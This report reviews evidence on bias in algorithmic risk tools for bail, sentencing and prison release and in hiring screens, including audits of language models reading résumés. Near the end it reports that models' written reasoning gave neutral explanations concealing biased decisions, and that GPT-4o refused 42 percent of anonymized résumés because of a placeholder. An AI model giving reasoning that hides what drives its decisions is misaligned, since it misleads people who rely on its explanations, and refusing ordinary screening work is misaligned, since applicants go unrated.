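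A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that this duty covered test scores. The service had known for years about concerns that the tests were culturally biased, but it kept using them without doing the research it could have done to check. The other two judges thought the duty covered facts such as a prisoner's age and criminal record. On their reading, the service had to record the scores correctly but did not have to validate the tests.

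Ewert lost his constitutional claims, partly because he could not prove that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. The statute helped him because it made the prison service responsible for checking the tools. In Wisconsin, the lack of a local validation study led only to a warning. An American legislature could impose a duty like Canada's without any change in constitutional law.

The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not say what a validation study would have to find. A study could show that the scores were calibrated for Indigenous prisoners even if the false positive rate was much higher for them than for other prisoners.

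### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates these tools directly through its AI Act, adopted in 2024, so the rules apply even if no prisoner sues. The Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classifies as high-risk.

One of the EU AI Act's bans covers predictions that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. The law firm Wiggin cites an example from the European Commission's guidelines, a police system that uses only age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover all crime prediction, and the act lists tools that do not rely solely on profiling among its high-risk systems. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the act too broadly when they say it bans reoffending tools in general. The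 boundary between banned and high-risk tools is still uncertain, because EU law defines profiling broadly enough to include most automated evaluation of personal data.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes reoffending tools used by police or prison authorities and software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Providers must document how their systems work, make human oversight possible, and look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The act does not specify which difference between groups to measure or how large a difference is acceptable, so a provider still has to choose among the fairness criteria. It is unclear whether a simple points scale counts as AI.

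A provider may need data on ethnicity or religion to find a bias, but EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, extends the exception to organizations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must keep the data secure, share it with nobody else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

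This exception suits methods that need group data only during development, such as reweighing or constrained training. Setting separate thresholds by ethnicity would require knowing every new applicant's ethnicity, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. In hiring, separate thresholds would probably also be direct discrimination, the EU's equivalent of disparate treatment. Developers do not need the exception to compare results by sex, age or nationality, as Singh and Castillo did for RisCanvi, because EU privacy law does not include those traits in its specially protected categories.

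The 2026 amendments also postponed the August 2, 2026, start date of the high-risk duties for both reoffending tools and hiring screens, according to the National Law Review.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | February 2, 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to correct bias | July 27, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for new reoffending tools and hiring screens | December 2, 2027 |
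| High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| High-risk duties for older systems meant for private employers | Only if the design changes significantly |

In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that regulators had not announced any enforcement of the act's bans. The duties for high-risk systems could take much longer to have an effect. A company that begins selling a hiring screen in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without ever having to meet those duties. If RisCanvi counts as AI, the version Catalan prisons now use would not have to comply until August 2030.

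## Evidence from courts and prisons

Only data from real cases can show whether a risk tool widens or narrows racial gaps. Researchers have studied whether a tool's scores are equally accurate for different groups, whether judges decide differently when they see the scores, and whether the gaps between groups then shrink. The findings on these questions don't always agree. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) describes a pretrial tool whose scores were biased by race. When several jurisdictions adopted it, the racial gap in release did not grow, and more defendants, both Black and white, were released without posting money.

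None of the field studies below compared the same tool with and without a fairness constraint. The PSA has no such constraint, and the tools in Kentucky and Virginia were ordinary point scores. PATTERN comes closest, because officials revised it to reduce disparities. The studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of adopting a risk tool than about the effects of adding a constraint.

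### Accuracy by race

Most of the research concerns accuracy. Researchers often measure it as the share of pairs of people that a tool ranks correctly, as Corbett-Davies and Goel did in Broward County. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* reports 61 percent for new arrests and 66 percent for new violent arrests in Pierce County, Washington. Lawson and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 11 studies, covering six pretrial tools, that found about the same accuracy across racial groups. The Static-99R, a tool for people charged with or convicted of sex offenses, may be an exception, because it seems to predict less well for Indigenous and Hispanic people.

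Equal accuracy of this kind can still go with very unequal false positive rates, as it did for COMPAS.

Reviews can reach opposite conclusions because they cover different questions. Atkinson and Casagrande report that 79 percent of their 56 studies concluded that AI can or does contribute to bias in risk assessment, but those studies rely heavily on the Broward County data. Lawson and colleagues looked only for studies of how tools affected legal decisions, and most of those found no increase in racial disparities.

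### A review of 21 studies

Lawson and colleagues searched for research published since 2000 and asked experts for unpublished work until July 2023. They found 21 studies that compared racial gaps before and after a court or agency adopted a tool, examined them only afterward, or simulated the change. They also rated the quality of each study. All the studies were American, and 16 dealt with decisions before conviction, such as bail.

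| Effect on racial disparities | Studies | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (10 studies) or smaller (8 studies) | 18 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Larger | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In one of the favorable studies, non-white and Hispanic defendants had been 40 percent more likely than white defendants to stay in jail before trial, and the gap narrowed after judges began using a pretrial tool. The one strong study in the bottom row found that, among people on probation with low scores, white people received longer sentences than Black people.

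The count of 18 to 3 overstates the case for the tools. Only two of the five strong studies in the top row compared real decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Of the other three, one was a simulation and two had no data from before the tool. A study may also find no effect because it was too small to detect one.

Lawson and colleagues also sorted the studies roughly, listing a Virginia study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac among the three that found larger disparities, although it found no statewide effect on racial disparities. They conclude that there is enough evidence to support using risk tools, especially before trial. The studies better support the narrower claim that adopting a pretrial tool has not consistently made racial gaps worse.

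### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Judges in Kentucky already received a risk rating for each defendant when a 2011 law began recommending that they not require money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of advice from the effect of information. Since judges had the same ratings before and after the law, new information could not explain a change in their decisions.

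Using data on 142,089 cases, Albright measured how much more often judges waived money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law, then subtracted the change for high-risk defendants. The recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges had treated the two groups about equally at the same level of risk before the law, but a gap of about 10 points opened afterward among defendants rated low or moderate risk.

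Most of the racial difference arose between judges. In over half of Kentucky's counties, less than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a few the share is above 30 percent. Judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. A judge could therefore treat Black and white defendants alike and still contribute to a wider gap across the state.

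Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges political protection, because a judge who had followed it could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. That protection may have seemed weaker to elected judges in more racially mixed counties.

In the study, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants more often had high scores. A fairness constraint on the scores might therefore have removed about a third of the gap. It would not have prevented the rest, which came from judges departing from the recommendations.

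In 2018, Stevenson had studied the same law using more than a million cases and found less change in who went to jail. Judges set bail differently at first, but pretrial release rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also increased. After accounting for trends that already differed between regions, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention. This is compatible with Albright's result, because a defendant ordered to post bail may pay it and go home.

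### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The tool recommended an alternative to jail or prison for anyone who scored below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just above and just below the cutoff, who differed little except in the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Although the tool influenced judges, fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative received one.

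Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low scores, so total incarceration stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, which it should have done if the tool had helped judges pick out the riskiest people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

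Age explains part of this. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants had high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The table shows how much the tool worsened outcomes for young defendants relative to older ones, both in practice and in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation.

| | Actual use | Every recommendation followed |
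|---|---|---|
| Relative increase in chance of incarceration | 4 points | 15 points |
| Relative increase in sentence length | 12% | 53% |

In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration overall. Judges who overrode the tool gave up some of that reduction but spared young people longer sentences.

The study found no change in racial disparities statewide, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants relative to white ones. But the racial gap grew in the courts where the tool influenced judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. The statewide result may therefore be partly due to judges ignoring the tool.

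A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny found a similar pattern in low-risk cases. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges were more likely to reject a recommended alternative to jail when the defendant was Black. Black defendants received 6 percent fewer alternatives than similar white defendants, and their jail terms were about a month longer. This comparison does not show whether the gap was larger or smaller before Virginia had the tool.

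The lead researcher, Yi-Jen Ho, also argues that following the tool reduces reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, about 14 percent of people reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 26 percent if the judge incarcerated them. But judges may have jailed the people whose files looked worse in ways the score missed. Stevenson and Doleac avoided much of this problem by comparing people near the cutoff, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years.

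Virginia's separate tool for sex offenses had the unintended effect of shortening sentences on average, even though its recommendations could only lengthen the sentence range for high scorers. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face more criticism for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have protected them from that criticism, as the recommendation seems to have done in Kentucky.

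### Randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah

A randomized trial avoids most of these comparison problems. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges the PSA in some bail cases and withheld it in others for 30 months, from 2017 to 2019. The assignment depended on case numbers, which court staff gave out in sequence (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Every judge also had a police affidavit about the arrest and sometimes heard from the defense about the person's job and family.

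Utah ran a similar trial in four counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it using 9,855 first arrests. The judges decided from paper files alone, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The table is calculated from the counts and percentages published for the two trials. Release here means the judge did not require cash bail, although some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons.

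| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA system recommended release | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge chose release | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge and recommendation agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation made judges in both Dane County and Utah about 6 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In Dane County this did not change the overall use of cash bail, because judges became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. Utah judges were far harsher than the tool, so agreeing with it more often led them to release more people. Those who saw the PSA still set cash bail or ordered detention in 72 percent of the cases where it recommended release, compared with 80 percent among those who did not see it.

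The increase of about 5 percentage points in Utah is much too large to be due to chance. The published figures also imply that about 16 percent of defendants were rearrested within two years when judges did not have the PSA and 17 percent when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PSA scores made Dane County judges more accurate. No one can observe whether defendants given cash bail would have been rearrested if released, but random assignment gets around this. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants and judges release 750 in each. Of those released, 150 are rearrested in the half without scores and 130 in the half with them. Because random assignment makes the two halves alike, judges with scores must have set cash bail for 20 more of the people who would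 have been rearrested and released 20 more of those who would not.

In interim data from 1,891 cases, the judges' error rate did not change. The PSA system's recommendations, if followed every time, would have been less accurate than either group of judges at predicting missed court dates and violent arrests, mainly because following them would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

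The trial offers limited evidence on disparities. The 2020 study found that the PSA had little effect on racial differences in judges' decisions. It found suggestive evidence that the PSA widened the gap between men and women, with judges becoming more lenient toward women and stricter toward men rated risky. Sex is not an input to the PSA, so the difference came from how judges responded to it.

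In both trials, the same judges decided cases with and without the score, and a judge who sees scores in half the cases may start to think differently about the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate other judges and study how such effects can bias the result. A trial could therefore understate the effect of a county adopting the PSA for every case.

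### What the New York simulation left out

The most influential forecast of what risk tools could do was much more optimistic. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a model on past New York City bail cases and simulated detaining the defendants it ranked riskiest. They estimated that this could reduce crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by about 42 percent without increasing crime. Their main measure of crime was missing court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider when deciding bail.

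Unlike the field studies, this study tested fairness constraints. If people had been ranked by risk alone, about 90 percent of those detained would have been Black or Hispanic, slightly more than the 89 percent under the judges. Requiring equal release rates for each racial group would have lowered that figure to 82 percent, matching their share of all defendants. Crime would still have fallen by about 23 percent, more than nine-tenths of the reduction without the constraint.

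No place in the field studies came close to these gains, mainly because the simulation replaced judges, while the real tools only gave them advice, which they can ignore for years. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, cites a federal court's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time. The simulation also assumed that everyone would follow the same rule, but Kentucky's gap grew because judges in different counties responded differently.

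Some of the decisions counted as mistakes in the simulation may have been deliberate. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know the risk and think jail would be worse. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason. If so, a more accurate score would change fewer decisions than it did in the simulation.

The scores also contained limited information. Stevenson and Doleac built their own model of reoffending in Virginia, and even under ideal conditions it explained less than 3 percent of the variation. The model could still sort many people into higher and lower risk, but judges may already have known much of this from the criminal record.

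Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what a person will do without an intervention, not whether the intervention will help. Cash bail might prevent a new arrest for one high-risk defendant and make no difference for another. A third might lose a job because of it and become more likely to be arrested. If all three have the same score, a judge can't use it to decide which of them to treat differently, and a constraint that equalizes error rates doesn't add that information.

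### PATTERN in federal prisons

Officials have less room to override PATTERN because the law ties prisoners' credits to their risk level. People rated medium or high can earn credits, but they generally can't use them for early release unless a warden approves a petition.

The Justice Department published the first version of PATTERN, its risk assessment tool for federal prisoners, in 2019 and revised it in January 2020 after criticism that it would increase racial disparities. The department removed age at first arrest or conviction as an input, along with whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to serve the sentence. Both can reflect policing and bail decisions as well as conduct.

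In December 2021, the National Institute of Justice's review found that the tool overpredicted general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. On the violence scale, it underpredicted risk for some minority groups. Officials had also made mistakes in building and scoring the tool, and NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people were in the wrong risk category. The department corrected the scoring and moved the cut points that year.

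Figures the institute published in 2024 show how much of the gap remained. Combining the error rates for men gives the share of men PATTERN misclassified at the cutoff between low and medium risk.

| | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rated medium or high | 20% | 11% |
| Wrongly rated low or minimum | 12% | 16% |
| All errors | 32% | 27% |

These are shares of all men in each group, so they are smaller than the error rates. PATTERN was somewhat less accurate for Black men, and its mistakes more often went against Black prisoners and in favor of white ones.

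Nobody can say whether PATTERN widened or narrowed racial disparities in release, because the First Step Act created the tool and the credits together, leaving no earlier credit system to serve as a baseline. Researchers could still compare the effects of the current cut points with those of a higher cutoff for everyone.

The Bureau of Prisons still uses PATTERN in 2026. Congressional auditors found this year that the bureau had missed assessment deadlines. These delays are another source of unfairness, and better scoring cannot fix it, because a prisoner whose risk level has fallen gets no benefit until someone updates the score.

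## Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a May 2026 paper by Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues, is the largest study of a hiring screen in real use. It found adverse impact, meaning a gap in selection rates large enough to fail the four-fifths rule, even though the vendor, pymetrics, had tried to prevent it. Pymetrics scores applicants on how they play online games and aims to remove bias from each model it builds. In 2021, outside researchers funded by pymetrics inspected seven of its models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

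### Passing overall, failing by position

The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. They applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies. To build a model, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job as examples of good candidates and compared them with the results of random players from its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

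The researchers first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had done in its published analysis, and then tested each position separately. A position failed for a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Because hundreds of tests will produce some failures by chance, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the failures to 5 percent.

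| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Failed before correction | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Failed after correction | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of group's applications sent to positions that failed after correction | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

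The pooled ratios pass easily, but a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed for that group. After correction, about 17 percent of computer and mathematical positions failed for Black applicants, compared with 3 percent of sales positions. Failures for women were much rarer, at fewer than 2 percent of positions.

The test compares each group with whichever group did best in that position. The best group's result is partly due to luck, so the test exaggerates gaps somewhat. This exaggeration can't explain the main result, because the same test found almost no failures for white or Hispanic applicants.

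Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the pooled result by describing a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Judging by the figures, a simpler explanation is that averaging hides large gaps in some positions, even if no position favors Black applicants. In the 82 positions that failed for Black applicants, matching the best-treated group would have taken 11,513 more recommendations on 39,986 applications, an average shortfall of 29 percentage points. Spread over every application from a Black applicant, the shortfall is only about 7 points, too small to fail the four-fifths rule.

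Employers who relied on the pooled figures would have had no warning. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected the vendor's algorithms to be an example of best practice, because its published audits showed no measurable bias. New York City's audit rules have the same weakness, because they let a vendor supply data from several employers and the city's sample calculation appears to pool the data.

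### Why a constraint can fail after training

The study does not establish why pymetrics's constraint failed, but this can happen for several ordinary reasons. For example, job applicants may differ from the people on whom the developer checked the model. Suppose a model recommends 80 percent of fast players and 30 percent of slow ones. In the developer's sample, half of each racial group is fast, so the model recommends 55 percent of both groups and the impact ratio is 1. If 70 percent of white applicants but only 40 percent of Black applicants are fast, the same model will recommend 65 percent of the white applicants and 50 percent of the Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.77.

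Small samples are another possible cause. If a developer checks a model on 50 Black players, the measured recommendation rate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. A model that would recommend 43 percent of Black applicants and 55 percent of white ones, a ratio of 0.78, could easily show rates of 50 and 55 percent in the check and pass. A developer who tries many models and keeps those that pass will tend to include some that passed by chance.

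Like New York City's median test, a check at one threshold can miss a gap at another. Some of pymetrics's clients divided the recommended applicants into two tiers and others used five, so a check at 0.5 might not match an employer's cutoff.

A vendor could catch all of these problems by repeating the test on each position's actual applicants. But that requires knowing their race, and each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask. About 60 percent of applicants in the data have no recorded race, and fewer than half of the positions had enough information to run the test for Black applicants. The researchers expect that they undercounted the failures as a result. They probably did undercount the positions that failed, but the impact ratios could be too high or too low if people who report their race perform differently from people who don't.

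The study also can't show that any employer broke the law. It has no data on job performance, so it can't establish whether the games identify good workers or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked just as well. American law also didn't cover many of the applications, since only about a third of the applicants whose country is known were in the United States.

### Rejection by many employers at once

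When many employers buy screening models from one vendor, an applicant rejected by one model may also score poorly on the others. Pymetrics kept applicants' game results for 330 days and used different models to score the same results. The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies that shared a model got the same score from both.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. If each application had carried the average 42 percent chance of rejection, independently of the others, about 3 percent would have been rejected from all four. In a more careful comparison, the researchers used the rejection rates of the positions people had actually applied to, and again found more total rejection than independent decisions would produce. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were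 rejected from all ten. This rate is striking, but it represents only about 21 of 522 people. Few people applied to that many positions, since 84 percent of applicants had applied through pymetrics only once.

Some of this overlap would exist without a shared vendor, since employers judging applicants separately would still reject many of the same weak ones. For comparison, the researchers used an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections closely matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants vary much more, so the contrast is only modest evidence that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections.

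The researchers also had pymetrics run about 1,000 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, though a recommendation only gets an applicant in front of a recruiter. In practice, people don't apply everywhere. When the researchers sampled only from models that shared applicants with the ones a person had actually faced, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent. If the models' decisions had been independent, it would have taken 10.

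Group fairness constraints don't prevent every employer from rejecting the same people. Suppose ten employers consider the same applicants, and each rejects 40 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. If they all reject the same people, 40 percent of applicants are rejected by all ten, compared with about one in 10,000 if the employers decide independently. The impact ratio is 1 in both cases because each employer selects men and women at the same rate.

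Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, and Deborah Hellman had set out the moral objection in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision usually does not wrong the person it affects. An employer who rejects people for a silly reason makes a mistake, but the applicant can try another employer with different quirks. When the same algorithm, or several built on the same data, controls access to a broad range of jobs, however, one arbitrary rule can keep a person out of much of the labor market. A harm that large needs a justification that an arbitrary rule cannot supply. Making every algorithm free of arbitrariness may be impossible, so they favor keeping the same people from being rejected every time, for example by adding some randomness to the decisions.

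How far this applies to pymetrics depends on whether the games measure something the jobs require, which the data do not establish. If they do, repeated rejection is closer to what happens to an applicant who lacks a needed qualification, which is hard on the applicant but not arbitrary. If the games mostly measure noise, people are being rejected repeatedly because of how they played one set of games on one day.

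### Balanced shortlists

Some employers apply a fairness constraint to the shortlist and leave the final choice to a manager. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) shows why a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women can lead to unequal numbers of hires, even if the manager is unbiased and the two groups are equally able.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for a job, and a screening algorithm must shortlist the top 10 of each. It shortlists a third of the women but only a seventh of the men, so the shortlisted women have lower average scores. A manager then hires 10 of the 20. If the manager ranks candidates exactly as the algorithm does, about 7 men and 3 women will be hired, the same as with no constraint. If the manager's judgments are unrelated to the algorithm's, the manager will rate the shortlisted women as highly as the men on average, and about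 5 of the 10 hires will be women. The more closely the two rankings agree, the less the constraint increases the number of women hired.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies. They trained one model to predict which applicants would pass résumé screening and another to predict which shortlisted candidates would get past the first interview. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43. They then simulated shortlists with equal numbers of men and women for jobs where most applicants were men.

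| Share of women | Applicants | Shortlist | After first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |

The constraint helps, but about half of the gain disappears at the next stage. The simulation includes no prejudiced managers, although an observer could easily blame the loss on managers' prejudice.

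These figures are estimates from a simulation, not data on actual hires. Both models use the same résumés, but a real manager also learns things in the interview that no résumé contains, so the true agreement between screen and manager may be lower than 0.43. If it is, a balanced shortlist would do more good than the simulation suggests. Managers who know that a list is balanced might also doubt the women on it.

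Parasurama and Ipeirotis recommend a screen that complements the manager's judgment instead of imitating it. It would still shortlist equal numbers of men and women, but choose those whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In further simulations, this produced the most diverse hires of the seven methods they compared, with little loss of quality. However, they had no performance data, so they had to invent the quality scores. Requiring equal selection rates slightly reduced the share of women, because recruiters at these companies had been passing women at a higher rate than men. American employers would need legal advice before using any method that gives women a lower cutoff.

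Incentives can also keep a balanced shortlist from leading to balanced hiring. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) describes a 2016 Facebook policy that gave recruiters a bonus point for each hire who added to diversity. The managers who made the final decisions got no such bonus and turned down many of the candidates, and recruiters went back to their old methods.

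### Exploration and tests with real applicants

A screening algorithm trained on past hires tends to favor the kinds of people a company already knows. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested an algorithm that gives applicants extra credit when the estimate of their chances is uncertain. Suppose a model estimates that interviewing one candidate has a 20 percent chance of leading to a hire, give or take 1 point, based on 2,000 similar past applicants. For a second candidate, it has only 30 similar applicants and estimates a 15 percent chance, give or take 7 points. An ordinary model selects the first candidate. A model that adds the margin of error to each estimate scores the candidates at 21 and 22, so it selects the second, and the company learns something about people it rarely interviews.

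"Hiring as Exploration" uses a large company's past applications for professional jobs to test a screening model that favors applicants it is less certain about, in order to learn more about them. Compared with the company's recruiters, this model chose candidates who were more likely to be hired and a more diverse group, without any constraint on race. An ordinary model also improved the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The result is promising because the usual trade-off between candidate quality and diversity did not appear. But it comes from historical records, not a live trial, so the researchers had to estimate how applicants whom the company never interviewed would have done. The study also measures quality by the company's own hiring decisions, not job performance.

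Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two field experiments on technology recruitment for *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2023). In the first, they varied whether applicants expected to be assessed by AI or by a person. Women were less likely than men to finish the application, but the gap was smaller when applicants expected AI. A follow-up survey suggested that women expected less bias from AI. In the second experiment, evaluators rated women lower than men when they saw only the applications, but not when they also saw each applicant's AI score.

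The two effects together could more than double the share of women among the top applicants in some cases. Neither experiment tested a fairness constraint, and the benefit depends on the scores, because evaluators who defer to a score will also defer to a biased one. However, Avery and colleagues calculate that the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to leave them worse off than they would be without AI.

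### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to read a résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant. Unlike the pymetrics models, these models receive the applicant's name, so researchers test them by changing the name on an otherwise identical résumé. This isolates the effect of the name, but a model that passes may still produce unequal selection rates, because real applicants differ in more than their names.

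The audits have reached conflicting results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applicants with distinctively Black or white names. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, recommended white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favored women.

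Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in the training that follows the initial stage, when companies teach models how to respond to people. That is plausible, but only one model in the audit dates from 2023, and the later ones vary a good deal. One small model from Meta had the largest gap in favor of Black applicants, while a bigger model from the same family had almost none.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a bias toward men when they asked models to estimate salaries rather than make interview decisions. Five models assessed male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1 to 3 percent on average. One possible reason is that the models reproduce the pay gap in their training data, even if they would not reject a woman for an interview. The versions also differed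 in wording, with men described as "decisive", for example, and women as "empathetic". When the researchers made the wording identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Race and sex can also interact. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier audit of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower.

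The details of the prompt also matter. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling models to ignore race and sex kept gaps in interview rates small in simple tests. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Even with the instruction still in place, the gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations that did not reveal the bias.

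The same gap in selection rates produces a lower impact ratio when an employer selects a smaller share of applicants. If a screen recommends 53 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, the impact ratio is 0.94. If it recommends 10 percent and 7 percent, the gap is still three points, but the ratio is 0.70.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compares two remedies that any employer could try. Five models rated Japanese résumés from 1 to 10, with only the first name changed, and résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to disregard name and sex made no meaningful difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, but GPT-4o then refused to answer 42 percent of the time, apparently because the placeholder that replaced the name triggered its safety filter. An employer that treated those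 refusals as rejections would have turned away candidates the model had not rated.

Removing names from résumés leaves other clues to race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. The models' recommendations again differed by race.

Their own remedy changes the model's internal calculations. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, and race or sex often corresponds to a particular direction in that space. Karvonen and Marks found the direction by comparing the average numbers for texts about, say, Black and white people. They then moved every new text to the midpoint along it:

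v′ = v + (b − v·u)u,

where v is the model's list of numbers at some step, u is the direction, v·u is how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about Black people average 3 on this scale and texts about white people average 1, every résumé is set to 2. Everything else the model has represented stays the same.

This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, including in the test with college names. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by less than half a percentage point for two of the models and by up to 3.7 points for a third. The evidence is better than it is for prompting, because Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from one set of texts and tested them on quite different ones. But an employer can do this only with a model whose internal numbers it can read and change. An employer that rents a commercial model over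 the internet would have to rely on the company that runs it.
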